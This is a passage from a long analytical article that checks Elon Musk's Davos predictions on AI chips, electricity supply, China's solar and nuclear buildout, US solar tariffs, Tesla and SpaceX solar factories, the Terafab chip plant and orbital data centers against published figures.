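Musk's prediction was already true in a weak sense when he made it, because two months earlier Nadella had described having chips he couldn't plug in. Musk must have meant the stronger claim that factories outside China would make more AI chips than the industry as a whole could turn on. The evidence to early December doesn't support that claim for 2026. The only stockpile of known size is at most about 2 percent of the year's output, Nvidia was still short of supply, and Amazon was buying racks early for fear of losing them. A much larger surplus could exist in private warehouses, but its owners would have had to keep buying chips at full price while it grew.

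Because Musk said "maybe," this is a missed date more than a failed prediction. His claim is considerably more plausible for 2027. The estimate he cited in August has space and power for about 33 GW of chips that year, only slightly more than the roughly 30 GW that manufacturers made in 2026. If output reaches 50 GW, there will be more chips than space and power to run them. But companies that can see a power shortage coming will probably postpone their orders, as in the Amazon example, so the shortage might show up as disappointing Nvidia sales rather than warehouses full of unused chips.

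## China's solar buildout and what it shows

Musk exempted China from his prediction because its electricity supply is growing so quickly, and he was right about the growth. Chinese power plants generated about 484 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That equals 55 GW running all year, about four times the American increase. But his figure for solar installation was about three times too high, and the figure given in the interview for nuclear capacity under construction in China was more than double the actual amount. China is also an awkward case for his main claim, because its AI companies have plenty of electricity but too few chips.

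Musk said solar is "the biggest thing in China", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. That is true of growth, since solar supplied about 69 percent of the increase in electricity generation in 2025, but not of total generation. Solar produced 11 percent of China's electricity that year, while plants that burn fuel, mostly coal, produced 60 percent.

### Factories, panels and installations

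Musk said that China could make 1,500 GW of solar equipment a year and was installing more than 1,000 GW. The first figure is about right for wafers, the slices of purified silicon that factories turn into solar cells and then assemble into panels. At the end of 2025, China could make 1,500 GW of wafers a year but only 1,100 GW of panels, according to China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) figures in TaiyangNews' *CPIA*.

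TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports that CPIA counted 574.5 GW of Chinese solar modules in 2025, 53 percent of what the factories could have made. The *China 2025 Country Update* from IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research program, gives an earlier CPIA figure of 620 GW. The statistics bureau reports 833 GW of solar cells, but that exceeds CPIA's total for the whole world, so it probably includes some double counting.

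Installations were lower still. China added a record 315 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 415 GW. Most of the difference is probably because China's official figure is alternating-current capacity, while IEA PVPS normally counts the panels' direct-current capacity. Panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to the alternating current that grids use. Developers usually install more panels than the inverters can handle at once, because panels rarely reach their full rating.

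| Solar in China, 2025 | GW a year |
|---|---|
| Factory capacity for wafers | 1,500 |
| Factory capacity for cells | 1,400 |
| Factory capacity for modules | 1,100 |
| Modules made | 575 to 620 |
| Installed in China, counting panels | 415 |
| Installed in China, official figure | 315 |

Musk may have confused annual installations with module capacity, the only yearly figure a little over 1,000 GW. Or he may have meant China's total installed solar capacity, which passed 1,000 GW during 2025 and reached 1,202 GW by December. The second mistake seems more likely, since he was talking about deployment.

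China exports or stores the panels it makes but doesn't install. Subtracting 415 GW from the two output figures leaves 160 to 205 GW, though exports could be higher if companies also sold old stock. In the first nine months of 2025, module exports rose 5.9 percent and cell exports rose 90 percent, according to TaiyangNews' *China’s 9M 2025 Solar PV Exports Rise As Prices Rebound*. Factories in other countries assemble those cells into panels, so trade figures for finished panels understate how much of the world's solar equipment comes from China.

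Musk's figure was even further off in 2026. China added 110.83 GW from January to September, down 54 percent from a year earlier, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026), and another 12.86 GW in October, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). PV Tech's *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound* reported that analysts expected 160 to 200 GW for the whole year.

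China's solar installations have slowed mainly because the country changed how it pays for solar power. Owners of new plants used to get a guaranteed price, but plants completed after 1 June 2025 must sell their power at market prices. Developers rushed to meet the deadline and installed more than 92 GW in May 2025, according to TaiyangNews. In April 2026 they installed 10 GW, 79 percent less than a year earlier, according to Anika Patel's *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (2026). Module production also fell 35 percent in the first half of 2026. CPIA expects Chinese installations to recover from 2027, but only to 270 to 320 GW a year by 2030.

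### The nuclear figure

China had about 40 GW of nuclear reactors under construction at the time of the interview, compared with the 100 GW that Fink or Musk mentioned. Guo's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030* (2026) cites a China Nuclear Energy Association count of 35 reactors totaling 41.9 GW at the end of 2025. EIA's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) lists 36 reactors totaling 38.9 GW in May 2026.

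The 100 GW figure probably includes reactors that are already running. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* gives 62 GW in operation and 43 GW under construction, a total of 105 GW. Alternatively, the speaker could have confused the capacity under construction with China's target of 110 GW in operation by 2030.

Forty gigawatts of nuclear capacity is still a lot, because reactors run almost all the time. China's reactors produced about 90 percent of their maximum output in 2025. At that rate, the reactors under construction will supply an average of some 35 to 38 GW, about as much as China will get from the solar panels it installed in 2025 alone. Chinese companies take five to seven years to build a reactor, so Musk was right to pay more attention to solar.

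### How much power a year of solar supplies

Musk divided 1,000 GW of installations by four to get 250 GW of steady power, half of average American use. Both the 1,000 GW figure and the divisor of four are too favorable.

China's solar plants generated 1,173 terawatt-hours in 2025. Their capacity grew from about 888 GW to 1,202 GW over the year, so it averaged roughly 1,045 GW. At full output all year, that much capacity would have generated about 9,150 terawatt-hours. The capacity factor was therefore 12.8 percent, about half the 25 percent Musk assumed.

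At that capacity factor, the 315 GW that China installed in 2025 produces an average of 40 GW, or 8 percent of American use. Musk's answer was six times too high because he overstated installations about threefold and the output of each panel twofold. Solar plants generated 334 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, an average increase of 38 GW, which supports the 40 GW estimate. If China installs 180 GW in 2026, the new plants will add only about 23 GW of average power.

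The capacity factor is low partly because of where the panels are. Almost half of the capacity China added in 2025 went to homes and businesses, mainly on roofs, where panels can't turn to follow the sun. Many of those roofs are in the cloudier east of the country.

China also wastes a growing share of its solar power. When a grid can't take all the electricity available, its operator tells some plants to cut their output, which is called curtailment. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, calculates that the capacity factor of Chinese solar fell by 19 percent between 2022 and 2025, even though the weather became slightly more favorable. Officially reported curtailment explains only a quarter of the fall in solar and wind capacity factors, and he argues that unreported curtailment explains much of the rest. Some of the fall could also come from newer plants being in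 worse locations. Even at the 2022 capacity factor, the solar China installed in 2025 would supply about 50 GW, a tenth of American electricity use.

Musk's figure of 250 GW is closer to the average output Chinese panel factories could support each year than to what China actually adds. If the factories made 1,100 GW of panels a year and every panel were installed somewhere as sunny as Arizona, the panels would generate an average of 220 to 275 GW. China has never installed close to that many panels in a year, and its grid could not have absorbed the power.

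### What batteries can add

Musk described the 250 GW as steady power "paired with batteries". Batteries slightly lower a solar plant's average output because they typically return 85 to 90 percent of the electricity put into them.

Supplying a steady 250 GW from solar would take 3,500 gigawatt-hours of storage, assuming the panels produce enough for about ten hours a day and batteries cover the other fourteen. At the end of 2025, all of China's batteries and similar systems could hold 351 gigawatt-hours, about a tenth of that, according to IEA PVPS. At full power, they would run out after an average of 2.6 hours. Even the 40 GW that China's 2025 installations can really supply would need 560 gigawatt-hours of storage to last through the night, and more for a run of cloudy days.

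At night, China relies mostly on other power plants, especially coal. It added about 91 GW of fuel-burning plants in 2025, and in January 2026 it had another 206 GW of coal plants under construction, according to Myllyvirta. Data centers on China's grid get steady power because coal, hydroelectric and nuclear plants back up the solar panels. Solar accounts for most of the growth, but China has not shown that solar and batteries can run a large economy by themselves.

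Better rules would help China use the batteries it has. Myllyvirta found that storage operators have little financial incentive to charge when there is too much solar power and discharge when there is too little. Coal plants sell fixed amounts of electricity under long contracts, so they gain nothing by making room for solar at midday. Provinces also agree most of their electricity trades a year ahead, before anyone can know which will be sunny. He therefore blames the waste mainly on how China runs its grid rather than on a lack of power lines.

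### The 100-mile square

The square of solar panels that Musk said could power the United States, 100 miles on a side, covers 25.9 billion square meters. Its average output is

area × 1 kW per square meter × panel efficiency × share of ground covered × capacity factor.

Manufacturers rate their panels at 1 kilowatt of sunlight per square meter, roughly the strength of direct midday sun. A good modern panel turns about 22 percent of that into electricity. The answer depends most on how much of the ground the panels cover. If they lay flat and touched one another, the square would hold 5,700 GW of panels. At a capacity factor of 18 percent, they would produce over 1,000 GW on average, twice what the country uses.

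In practice, solar developers mount panels in rows that tilt to follow the sun from east to west, with gaps so that one row doesn't shade the next. They also need space for roads, inverters and drainage. A large American solar farm fits about a quarter of a megawatt of panels on an acre, so the panels cover about 28 percent of the land. At that spacing, the square would hold 1,600 GW.

| Layout | Ground covered | Panels in the square | Capacity factor | Average output | Side needed for 500 GW |
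|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no gaps | 100% | 5,700 GW | 18% | 1,030 GW | 70 miles |
| Musk's figures | 35% | 2,000 GW | 25% | 500 GW | 100 miles |
| Real spacing, desert site | 28% | 1,600 GW | 25% | 400 GW | 112 miles |
| Real spacing, average site | 28% | 1,600 GW | 20% | 320 GW | 125 miles |

The capacity factors here are based on the panels' rated capacity rather than the inverters', so they are lower than those American solar farms usually report. Musk's square is somewhat too small for a real solar farm, but even one 125 miles on a side would cover only about half of 1 percent of the contiguous United States.

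The estimate matches average output to average demand, so it leaves out storage and seasonal changes in output. Batteries would have to hold about 7,000 gigawatt-hours to supply 500 GW for fourteen hours. The nearly 52 GW of batteries on American grids in mid-2026 would hold about 200 gigawatt-hours if all of them could run for four hours. Seasonal changes are a harder problem, because panels produce much less in December than in June and no affordable battery can save summer electricity for winter. The country would need many more panels than a calculation based on averages indicates, or other power plants for the winter.

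The power would also need transmission lines. A large American long-distance line carries about 3 GW, so a single square in Nevada would need well over a hundred. Musk acknowledged that "you wouldn't want it all in one place", and spreading the panels out would shorten the lines. But developers would then need land, permits and grid connections in thousands of places, and getting these already delays American solar farms. The square shows that the United States has enough land and sunlight, but solar was not held back by a shortage of either.

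### American tariffs

When Fink asked why the United States was not building solar on this scale, Musk blamed American tariffs, which he said make solar equipment artificially expensive because China makes almost all of it. Kaizuka (2026), a presentation for IEA PVPS, estimates that China made 80 percent of the world's panels in 2025 and the United States about 3 percent.

The United States first put duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, after its Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers received subsidies and sold their products below fair value. A separate tariff on Chinese solar cells and panels rose to 50 percent in 2024. By then, Chinese companies had moved much of their production for the American market to Southeast Asia. In 2025 the United States also put duties on solar cells from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The rates ran from about 15 percent for one producer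 in Malaysia to more than 3,500 percent for Cambodian companies that had stopped cooperating with the investigation.

These duties keep out most Chinese panels, so Americans bear the cost mainly through higher prices for other panels. In 2025 a panel cost around 10 cents per watt in much of the world and 25 to 30 cents in the United States. Tariffs explain only part of the gap. American factories also cost more to run, and importers must prove that their panels contain no materials made with forced labor in Xinjiang, a region of western China that produces much of the world's solar-grade silicon. A complete solar farm in the United States costs somewhat more than a dollar per watt, so the gap of 15 to 20 cents adds roughly 15 percent to the cost of building one.

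That is a serious cost for a utility choosing between solar and gas, but a small one for an AI company. A data center that draws 1 GW around the clock would need 4 or 5 GW of panels, and the higher prices would add $600 million to $1 billion. The data center would cost at least $33 billion, based on the Abilene campus. Tariffs therefore can't explain why AI companies, including Musk's own, have chosen gas turbines for their largest sites.

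Solar installations in other countries are a rough test of his explanation. The European Union, which dropped its duties on Chinese panels in 2018, installed 65.7 GW in 2025, while the United States installed 43.2 GW despite using much more electricity. This fits Musk's argument, but Europe also has more expensive gas and stronger climate policies. India, like the United States, puts high duties on Chinese panels, and it still installed 55.9 GW. Tariffs probably slow American solar, but a country can build quickly despite them.

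The case for the tariffs is based on China's surplus of solar factories. Chinese companies can make far more panels than the world buys, so prices fell until several manufacturers lost money. TCL Solar alone expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan, about $500 million, in the first half of 2026. American factories can't compete for long with companies that sell at a loss, and if they close, buyers will depend on one country that could later raise prices or cut off supply. China has begun to address the surplus itself. In April 2026 it stopped refunding value-added tax on solar exports, which should raise the price of its panels abroad.

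Supporters of free trade reply that if China stopped selling panels, the ones already in American fields would keep working for decades, unlike power plants cut off from oil or gas, and the country would have time to find other suppliers. They add that cheap panels help every industry that uses electricity, not just the panel makers that tariffs protect. The goals of cheap panels and domestic manufacturing conflict in the short run, because new factories take years to build and developers pay higher prices in the meantime.

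Tariffs can raise costs for Musk's company Tesla, which is buying Chinese equipment for its planned American solar factories, but they would also protect the panels it makes from Chinese competition.

### Plenty of power, too few chips

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States, according to *China records historic green power shift* (Zheng, 2026). Yet its AI companies have much less computing power than their American competitors, mainly because they can't get enough advanced chips. This suggests that electricity is not the limiting factor for AI everywhere.

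The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022 and later extended the limits to high-bandwidth memory. It has changed the rules several times and has sometimes let Nvidia sell weaker or older chips. The Chinese government has added to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying some of these chips, because it wants domestic chipmakers to have customers.

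Those chipmakers can't simply replace Nvidia. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories print their finest circuits with older equipment. They have to repeat some steps several times, which slows production and spoils more chips.

Cheap electricity makes up for part of this. In 2025 the Chinese company Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its AI chips. It does about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but uses roughly four times as much power, so matching one Nvidia rack takes more than twice the electricity. China's electricity output grew enough in 2025 alone to run the Huawei equivalent of over 20 GW of Nvidia systems. But matching the rack also takes about 230 Huawei chips instead of 72, and extra electricity doesn't supply the additional chips.

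Chinese companies' choices also suggest that they are short of chips rather than electricity. Some have rented Nvidia chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, a practice that new American restrictions target. They would have little reason to go abroad for electricity. Myllyvirta estimates that Chinese wind and solar plants could have generated another 170 terawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, an average of 79 GW, if curtailment had not increased over the preceding years. All the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2026 would need roughly 60 GW at full load. The estimate comes from a model, and data centers could not have used all of the wasted power because much of it is in remote provinces or available only at certain hours. Still, it is hard to find a comparable surplus in the United States.

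Whether chips or electricity limit AI growth therefore depends on the country. Musk exempted China from his prediction, but he also called electricity "fundamentally" the limiting factor for AI, which is too general. Policy contributes to the shortages in both countries. Governments created China's chip shortage and could end it, while permits, connection queues and the Texas pause keep American data centers waiting for electricity that the country could generate. This weakens the possible defense that China's chip shortage is artificial while electricity is a physical need.

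The two shortages could offset each other if chips could be exported freely. In the estimate Musk cited in August, North America receives far more AI chips in 2027 than it can power. China could probably power the rest, but American export controls, which are meant to slow China's progress in AI and weapons, would keep most of them out. If the estimate is right, some of the world's best chips will sit unused in the United States until there is electricity to run them, while Chinese companies with spare electricity use worse ones.

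## The solar and chip factories planned by Tesla and SpaceX

At Davos, Musk set a target of 100 GW a year for American solar manufacturing, but he didn't make clear whether Tesla and SpaceX would each make that much or reach it together. Later events suggest he meant 100 GW each, or 200 GW combined. Energy Capital HTX, a Houston business news site, describes 100 GW by the end of 2028 as Tesla's own goal, and in November Musk said that SpaceX had ordered equipment for 100 GW a year.

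Both targets are far above American production and demand. American factories made roughly 22 GW of panels in 2025, about 3 percent of the world's total. The country installed 43.2 GW that year, so 100 GW a year would be more than twice the whole market. Foreign buyers are unlikely to take the rest while an American panel costs more than twice as much as a Chinese one. Musk's companies would probably have to be their own main customers, putting panels beside data centers or on satellites.

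### From silicon to panel

A solar panel starts as polysilicon, which is almost pure silicon made in a chemical plant. An ingot maker melts the polysilicon at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls the seed upward. The silicon freezes onto the seed as one large crystal, called an ingot. Diamond-coated wires then slice the ingot into wafers a little over a tenth of a millimeter thick.

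A cell factory adds traces of other elements, or thin extra layers, to create an electric field inside each wafer. Sunlight knocks electrons loose and the field pushes them in one direction, which produces a current. The factory also coats the cell to reduce reflection and prints fine metal lines on it to collect the current. A module factory then wires dozens of cells together and seals them behind glass to make a finished panel, which the industry calls a module.

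Most American solar factories only assemble modules, using cells imported from Asia, according to Electrek (2026). In 2025 the United States could make only a few gigawatts of cells a year and hardly any wafers. A company could therefore build 100 GW of module assembly capacity and still depend on China for nearly everything inside the modules.

Construction Dive puts the capacity of Tesla's current panel-assembly factory in Buffalo, New York, at a little over 300 megawatts a year. Reaching 100 GW would require about 300 times that capacity. In 2026, Tesla dropped its best-known solar product, a roof made of solar tiles, in favor of ordinary panels. The tiles never became more than an expensive niche product, according to Canary Media's *Tesla ditches solar roof*.

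### Tesla's plant near Houston

In March 2026, Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment from Suzhou Maxwell Technologies and other Chinese suppliers, according to CNBC and Reuters reports cited in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). Suzhou Maxwell makes production lines for solar cells. These machines should be easier to get than gas turbines, because Chinese panel makers already have more factories than they can use and so have little reason to order new machines. The Chinese government could still block exports of the machines.

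In July, Tesla applied for a Texas tax break for a plant it calls Project Crystal Sun, on a 3,050-acre site in Fort Bend County, southwest of Houston. Tesla would spend $10.1 billion on it between 2026 and 2028 and start commercial production in the first quarter of 2029. The equipment list covers ingots, wafers and cells, and the plant would supply solar farms, businesses and homes.

Tesla gave no annual capacity in its description of the project. Sayers (2026) speculated in *How Tesla's $10 Billion Factory Could Transform US Solar Production* that it could be 100 GW, but he got that number from SpaceX's equipment order for a different factory. In PV Tech's *Tesla plans US$10.1 billion vertically integrated solar cell plant in Texas*, an analyst estimated over 10 GW based on a comparison with the Korean company Qcells, which invested $2.5 billion for 3.3 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt,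 $10.1 billion would buy about 13 GW, and a 100 GW plant would cost $76 billion.

Tesla's payroll forecast suggests a plant that makes more than 13 GW a year. The company expects to employ 9,712 people there by 2033 and pay them $1.3 billion a year. At 13 GW, wages alone would come to 10 cents per watt, as much as a whole panel costs in much of the world. At 50 GW, they would be less than 3 cents. Either Tesla expects to make much more than 13 GW, which it could afford if its building costs were closer to China's, or the job figure is too high, and companies asking for tax breaks have an obvious reason to promise a lot of jobs.

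Tesla's next filing fits the lower estimate better. In November it applied for a tax break on a $3.1 billion polysilicon plant in Nueces County, Texas, which it would build by 2030 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030*). The German company Wacker spent about $2.5 billion on a Tennessee plant that can make 20,000 metric tons a year. At the same cost per ton of capacity, Tesla's plant would make about 25,000 tons a year. A watt of panel takes roughly 2 grams of polysilicon, so that would supply around 12 GW of panels a year. Tesla could build more cheaply than Wacker did a decade ago, or buy extra polysilicon from others. It will have to buy some at first anyway if Crystal Sun opens in early 2029 and the polysilicon plant doesn't open until 2030.

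Purifying enough polysilicon for 100 GW of panels a year would also need a little over 1 GW of continuous power, as much as a large data center. Once running, a year's worth of panels would generate the energy used to purify their polysilicon in less than a month, but the plant needs a grid connection or generators before any of the panels exist.

The plan depends heavily on subsidies. Tesla's July application lists a federal tax credit for making solar components in the United States, which pays about 16 cents per watt to a company that makes its own wafers, cells and modules. At 13 GW, that would be about $2 billion a year. But under current law the credit shrinks every year from 2030 and ends after 2032. Tesla expects to have only a fifth of the planned workforce in 2029 and to finish hiring in 2033, just after the credit ends. Even a one-year delay would cost Tesla much of the money.

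In September, the Lamar school district agreed to limit its taxes on the plant, and on 22 October the Fort Bend County commissioners approved four more agreements by 4 votes to 0. The agreements could give Tesla up to 35 years of local tax breaks on its equipment, according to *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks* (Lambert, 2026).

Tesla had not yet committed to building the plant in Texas when the commissioners voted. It told the state that it was considering a site elsewhere in the country and that Texas could not compete without tax breaks. Applicants have to argue something like this to qualify, so the claim isn't strong evidence that Tesla was undecided. According to Sayers, Musk confirmed the project on X in November, but a post is much less binding than a construction contract.

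### SpaceX's cells for satellites

SpaceX is planning its own solar factory at its Starlink site in Bastrop, Texas. It has applied for permits to build a two-story plant that would make 10 GW of solar cells a year, 5 GW on each floor, according to Parameter. The cells would go on its planned AI satellites. SpaceX's first satellite design has a peak power of 150 kilowatts, so 10 GW of cells would be enough for more than 60,000 satellites a year.

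Each kilogram adds to the cost of launch, so satellite makers avoid the heavy glass and aluminum frames that protect solar panels on the ground from hail and wind. In orbit, radiation knocks atoms out of place in a solar cell's crystal, which gradually reduces its output. Temperatures can also swing by more than 100 degrees when a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. However, panels on a satellite with a five-year life don't need to match the thirty-year life of ground panels.

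Satellite makers have traditionally used solar cells made of gallium arsenide and similar materials. These cells turn about 30 percent of sunlight into electricity and tolerate radiation well, but they can cost hundreds of times as much per watt as silicon. That is affordable for a few satellites but not for gigawatts of solar capacity.

SpaceX has chosen silicon heterojunction cells, which manufacturers already mass-produce for use on the ground. Very thin layers of non-crystalline silicon on both sides of the wafer stop electrons from getting lost at its surface. The process needs only about 200 degrees Celsius, so factories can use thinner, lighter wafers without warping them. SpaceX will get less power per square meter than from gallium arsenide, and the cells will probably age faster, but it can make far more of them.

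SpaceX's supplier of solar-cell production equipment is Singulus Technologies, a German machine maker with 325 employees. On 10 November 2026, Musk posted that SpaceX "has ordered 100 GW/year" of equipment from Singulus. The company's announcement, *Großauftrag von SpaceX für Produktionsanlagen zur Herstellung fortschrittlicher HJT-Solarzellen* (pressetext), describes a contract for one production line, to be delivered in the first half of 2027. Singulus plans to deliver more lines and eventually reach more than 100 GW of equipment.

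EconoTimes' *Singulus Secures SpaceX Solar Equipment Order Worth More Than €60 Million* (2026) notes that Singulus gave no time period for its 100 GW figure. That probably matters little, since the industry normally rates production lines by annual capacity. The difference between planning 100 GW and ordering it matters more. Singulus is listed in Frankfurt and must promptly publish any news that could move its share price, as Inside the Suits' *100 gigawatts, one line* (2026) explains, so it would almost certainly have had to announce an order for the full amount.

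The order Musk described would make Singulus a much larger company. *Musk Says SpaceX Has Ordered 100 GW a Year of Solar Manufacturing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Singulus's first line for SpaceX is worth over €60 million, more than the company's revenue in 2025. If each line makes 1 GW of cells a year, as large lines typically do, 100 GW a year would take 100 lines and cost about €6 billion at the same price. Singulus expects revenue of about €83 million in 2026. SpaceX has already lent it money twice, in March and October, and would probably have to finance much of any expansion.

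### Progress toward 100 gigawatts

Three years from Davos ends in January 2029. The table shows how far the companies had got by early December 2026.

| Site | What it would make | Capacity a year | Planned start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, New York (Tesla) | Modules, from cells made elsewhere | Over 0.3 GW | Already open | Operating |
| Fort Bend County, Texas (Tesla) | Ingots, wafers, cells and modules | Unpublished; about 13 GW at Qcells's costs | Early 2029 | Tax breaks approved; no firm commitment as of October |
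| Nueces County, Texas (Tesla) | Polysilicon | Unpublished; enough for about 12 GW at Wacker's costs | By 2030 | Tax break requested |
| Bastrop, Texas (SpaceX) | Cells for satellites | 10 GW | First line due in first half of 2027 | Permits requested; one line ordered |

Tesla could not be producing 100 GW a year by January 2029 on its own schedule, because Crystal Sun would only be starting production around then. The company plans to finish paying for the plant by the end of 2028, so it might claim to have the capacity on time, but it could not use most of that capacity with a fifth of the workers. SpaceX would have to install about 100 lines within two years of receiving the first one.

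Chinese companies have added solar factories faster than this, so the pace is possible in principle. But they had experienced workers and nearby suppliers, while Musk's companies have to train most of their workers. A combined 10 to 25 GW of cells by 2030 seems more realistic. That would still be several times what the United States could make in 2025. According to PVTIME's *$10.1bn! Tesla Unveils Giant Texas Solar Factory Plan*, new tariffs on imported solar equipment are due in December 2026. These should help Tesla sell its share of the cells.

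None of the planned factories would help with the electricity shortage Musk predicted for 2026 or 2027. Panels from Crystal Sun would arrive in 2029 at the earliest and would then need land, batteries and, in most cases, a grid connection. SpaceX's cells would help only if computing in orbit works.

### Terafab

Musk's companies are also planning a chip factory called Terafab. He had talked about it since Tesla's November 2025 shareholder meeting, where he suggested starting at 100,000 wafers a month and growing to a million. He raised it again on the January 2026 earnings call, predicting a chip shortage in three or four years, and launched the project in Austin on 21 March. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said, as quoted in Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*.

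Terafab would put almost the whole chipmaking process under one roof, including printing the circuits, making memory and packaging the finished chips. Its target is one terawatt (1,000 GW) of AI chips a year. At the launch, Musk put current world output at about 20 GW a year. He expected 100 to 200 GW of Terafab's annual output to stay on Earth, much of it in Tesla's cars and robots, and most of the rest to go into satellites.

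Intel, one of only three companies that make the most advanced processors, joined the project in April. Musk plans to use Intel's next manufacturing process, 14A, which should save Terafab years of developing its own. But the plans were still loose in May, when SpaceX's prospectus described the project as being in its "very early stages". SpaceX had only a general framework agreement with Tesla, and both Tesla and Intel were free to leave.

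The companies are building a smaller research factory first, beside Tesla's car plant in Austin. Construction began in April, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026). Musk expects the research factory to cost about $3 billion, process at most a few thousand wafers a month and be used mainly to try out ideas.

The main factory would be in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, on the site of an old coal power plant. SpaceX and Tesla announced the location on 6 August. They plan more than 100 million square feet of floor space, over five times that of the world's largest building, according to Fortune (2026). The first phase would cost at least $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, and Texas has offered a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*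 (2026).

SpaceX told the county in May that all the phases could cost up to $119 billion, but it has not promised to build them all. Terafab AI, the company set up for the project, told the state that each phase could make chips by itself and that it would decide on each later phase only after finishing the one before. Its tax agreement for the first phase gives a construction period from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028. One later phase would follow between 2029 and 2031, according to the Texas Comptroller. In return for county tax breaks, SpaceX has to invest only $5 billion by the end of 2030.

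The December start may have something to do with a federal tax credit that covers 35 percent of the cost of a chip factory. Under the law as Congress left it in 2025, construction has to begin before the end of 2026 to qualify. The credit also covers factories for solar ingots and wafers, and Tesla listed it in its application for Crystal Sun.

### How much Terafab could make

Even a million wafers a month would probably not yield a terawatt of chips. By the SemiAnalysis figures, about 109,000 of TSMC's N3 wafers would make 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. At that rate, 12 million wafers a year would make about 77 million chips. If each chip needed three kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, together they would draw about 230 GW. Rubin needs more than three kilowatts, but even at six the total would be less than half a terawatt. Some of the wafers would also have to go to memory.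 Twelve million wafers a year is roughly 70 percent of the capacity of all TSMC's factories, including those for older and simpler chips.

The first phase would be much smaller. A 2-nanometer factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month costs very roughly $28 billion, so $16.8 billion might pay for one that processes 30,000. By the same conversion, that would yield about 7 GW of AI chips a year, which is less than 1 percent of the target but about a quarter of what the industry made in 2026.

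Terafab might not add much to the world's chip supply at first, because it would need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which are already hard to get. Until ASML expands, TSMC, Samsung or Intel would otherwise have bought any machines that go to Grimes County. A firm order placed years ahead could help persuade ASML and its suppliers to expand, which would make Terafab more useful in the 2030s.

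Both companies argue that they have no alternative. In August, Tesla wrote that they would need "far more chips than current & future global production can supply" (Electrek, *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site*, 2026). Whether that is true depends on how soon they want a terawatt. If the industry's output keeps growing by 45 percent a year from 30 GW in 2026, it will reach a terawatt a year around 2036 without Terafab. But Musk's companies would have to share that output with everyone else, and growth that fast has rarely lasted a decade in any heavy industry.

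### Whether Terafab contradicts the Davos claim

Musk plans to build the largest chip factory in history even though he thinks the world will soon have more chips than it can power. He sees electricity as the limit on AI growth now, but expects chips to become the limit around 2029 or 2030. Chip factories take so long to build that anyone who expects a shortage in 2029 has to start in 2026, even if something else is scarce until then.

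The terawatt target also depends on solving the electricity problem. Each year's terawatt of new chips would add demand equal to twice the average electricity use of the United States. Even the 100 to 200 GW that Musk wants to keep on Earth equals 20 to 40 percent of American use, although cars and robots could do much of their charging at night. Terafab at full size therefore makes sense only if satellites can run most of its chips on sunlight. Otherwise, it would add to the surplus of unpowered chips that Musk warned about. The factory itself would rely on gas plants and large batteries for power.

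Musk's statements about the next year or two are harder to reconcile. Tesla wrote in early August that the world could not make enough chips for it and SpaceX. Three weeks later, Musk cited the forecast of 15 GW of idle chips in 2027. By the estimate above, Terafab's first phase would take two years at full output to make that many. If he trusted the forecast, he could build power plants, which his companies have done unusually quickly, and offer to run other companies' idle chips. He could reply that a surplus in 2027 would not relieve a shortage in 2032, and that data center chips don't suit robots or satellites.

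Musk's purchases suggest that he is already short of chips. Built In reports that he intends to keep buying every chip that Samsung, TSMC and Micron can sell him. He would have less reason to do that if he expected that, within a year, other companies would have gigawatts of chips they couldn't use.

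## Power, cooling and cost in an orbital data center

Musk predicted at Davos that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, by January 2029 at the latest. He repeated the forecast in February, when SpaceX acquired xAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. He was referring to orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips, power them with sunlight and send the results to Earth. SpaceX presented its first design, AI1, in June.

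Such a satellite can probably get enough power and stay cool. It could also work well for answering users' questions, though training a large model across thousands of satellites is much harder. The claim is weakest on cost. In 2026, computing in orbit would cost about four times as much as on the ground, and reaching Musk's target launch price wouldn't close that gap by itself.

### Sunlight in orbit

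Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, 36 percent more than the 1,000 watts at which manufacturers rate panels. A panel rated at 1 kilowatt therefore produces about 1.36 kilowatts in sunlight in space. Its average output depends on how long it spends in the Earth's shadow.

Most satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about 15 times a day and get sunlight only about 60 percent of the time, according to *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). The panel would average about 0.8 kilowatts in such an orbit, and the satellite would need batteries to run its chips in the dark.

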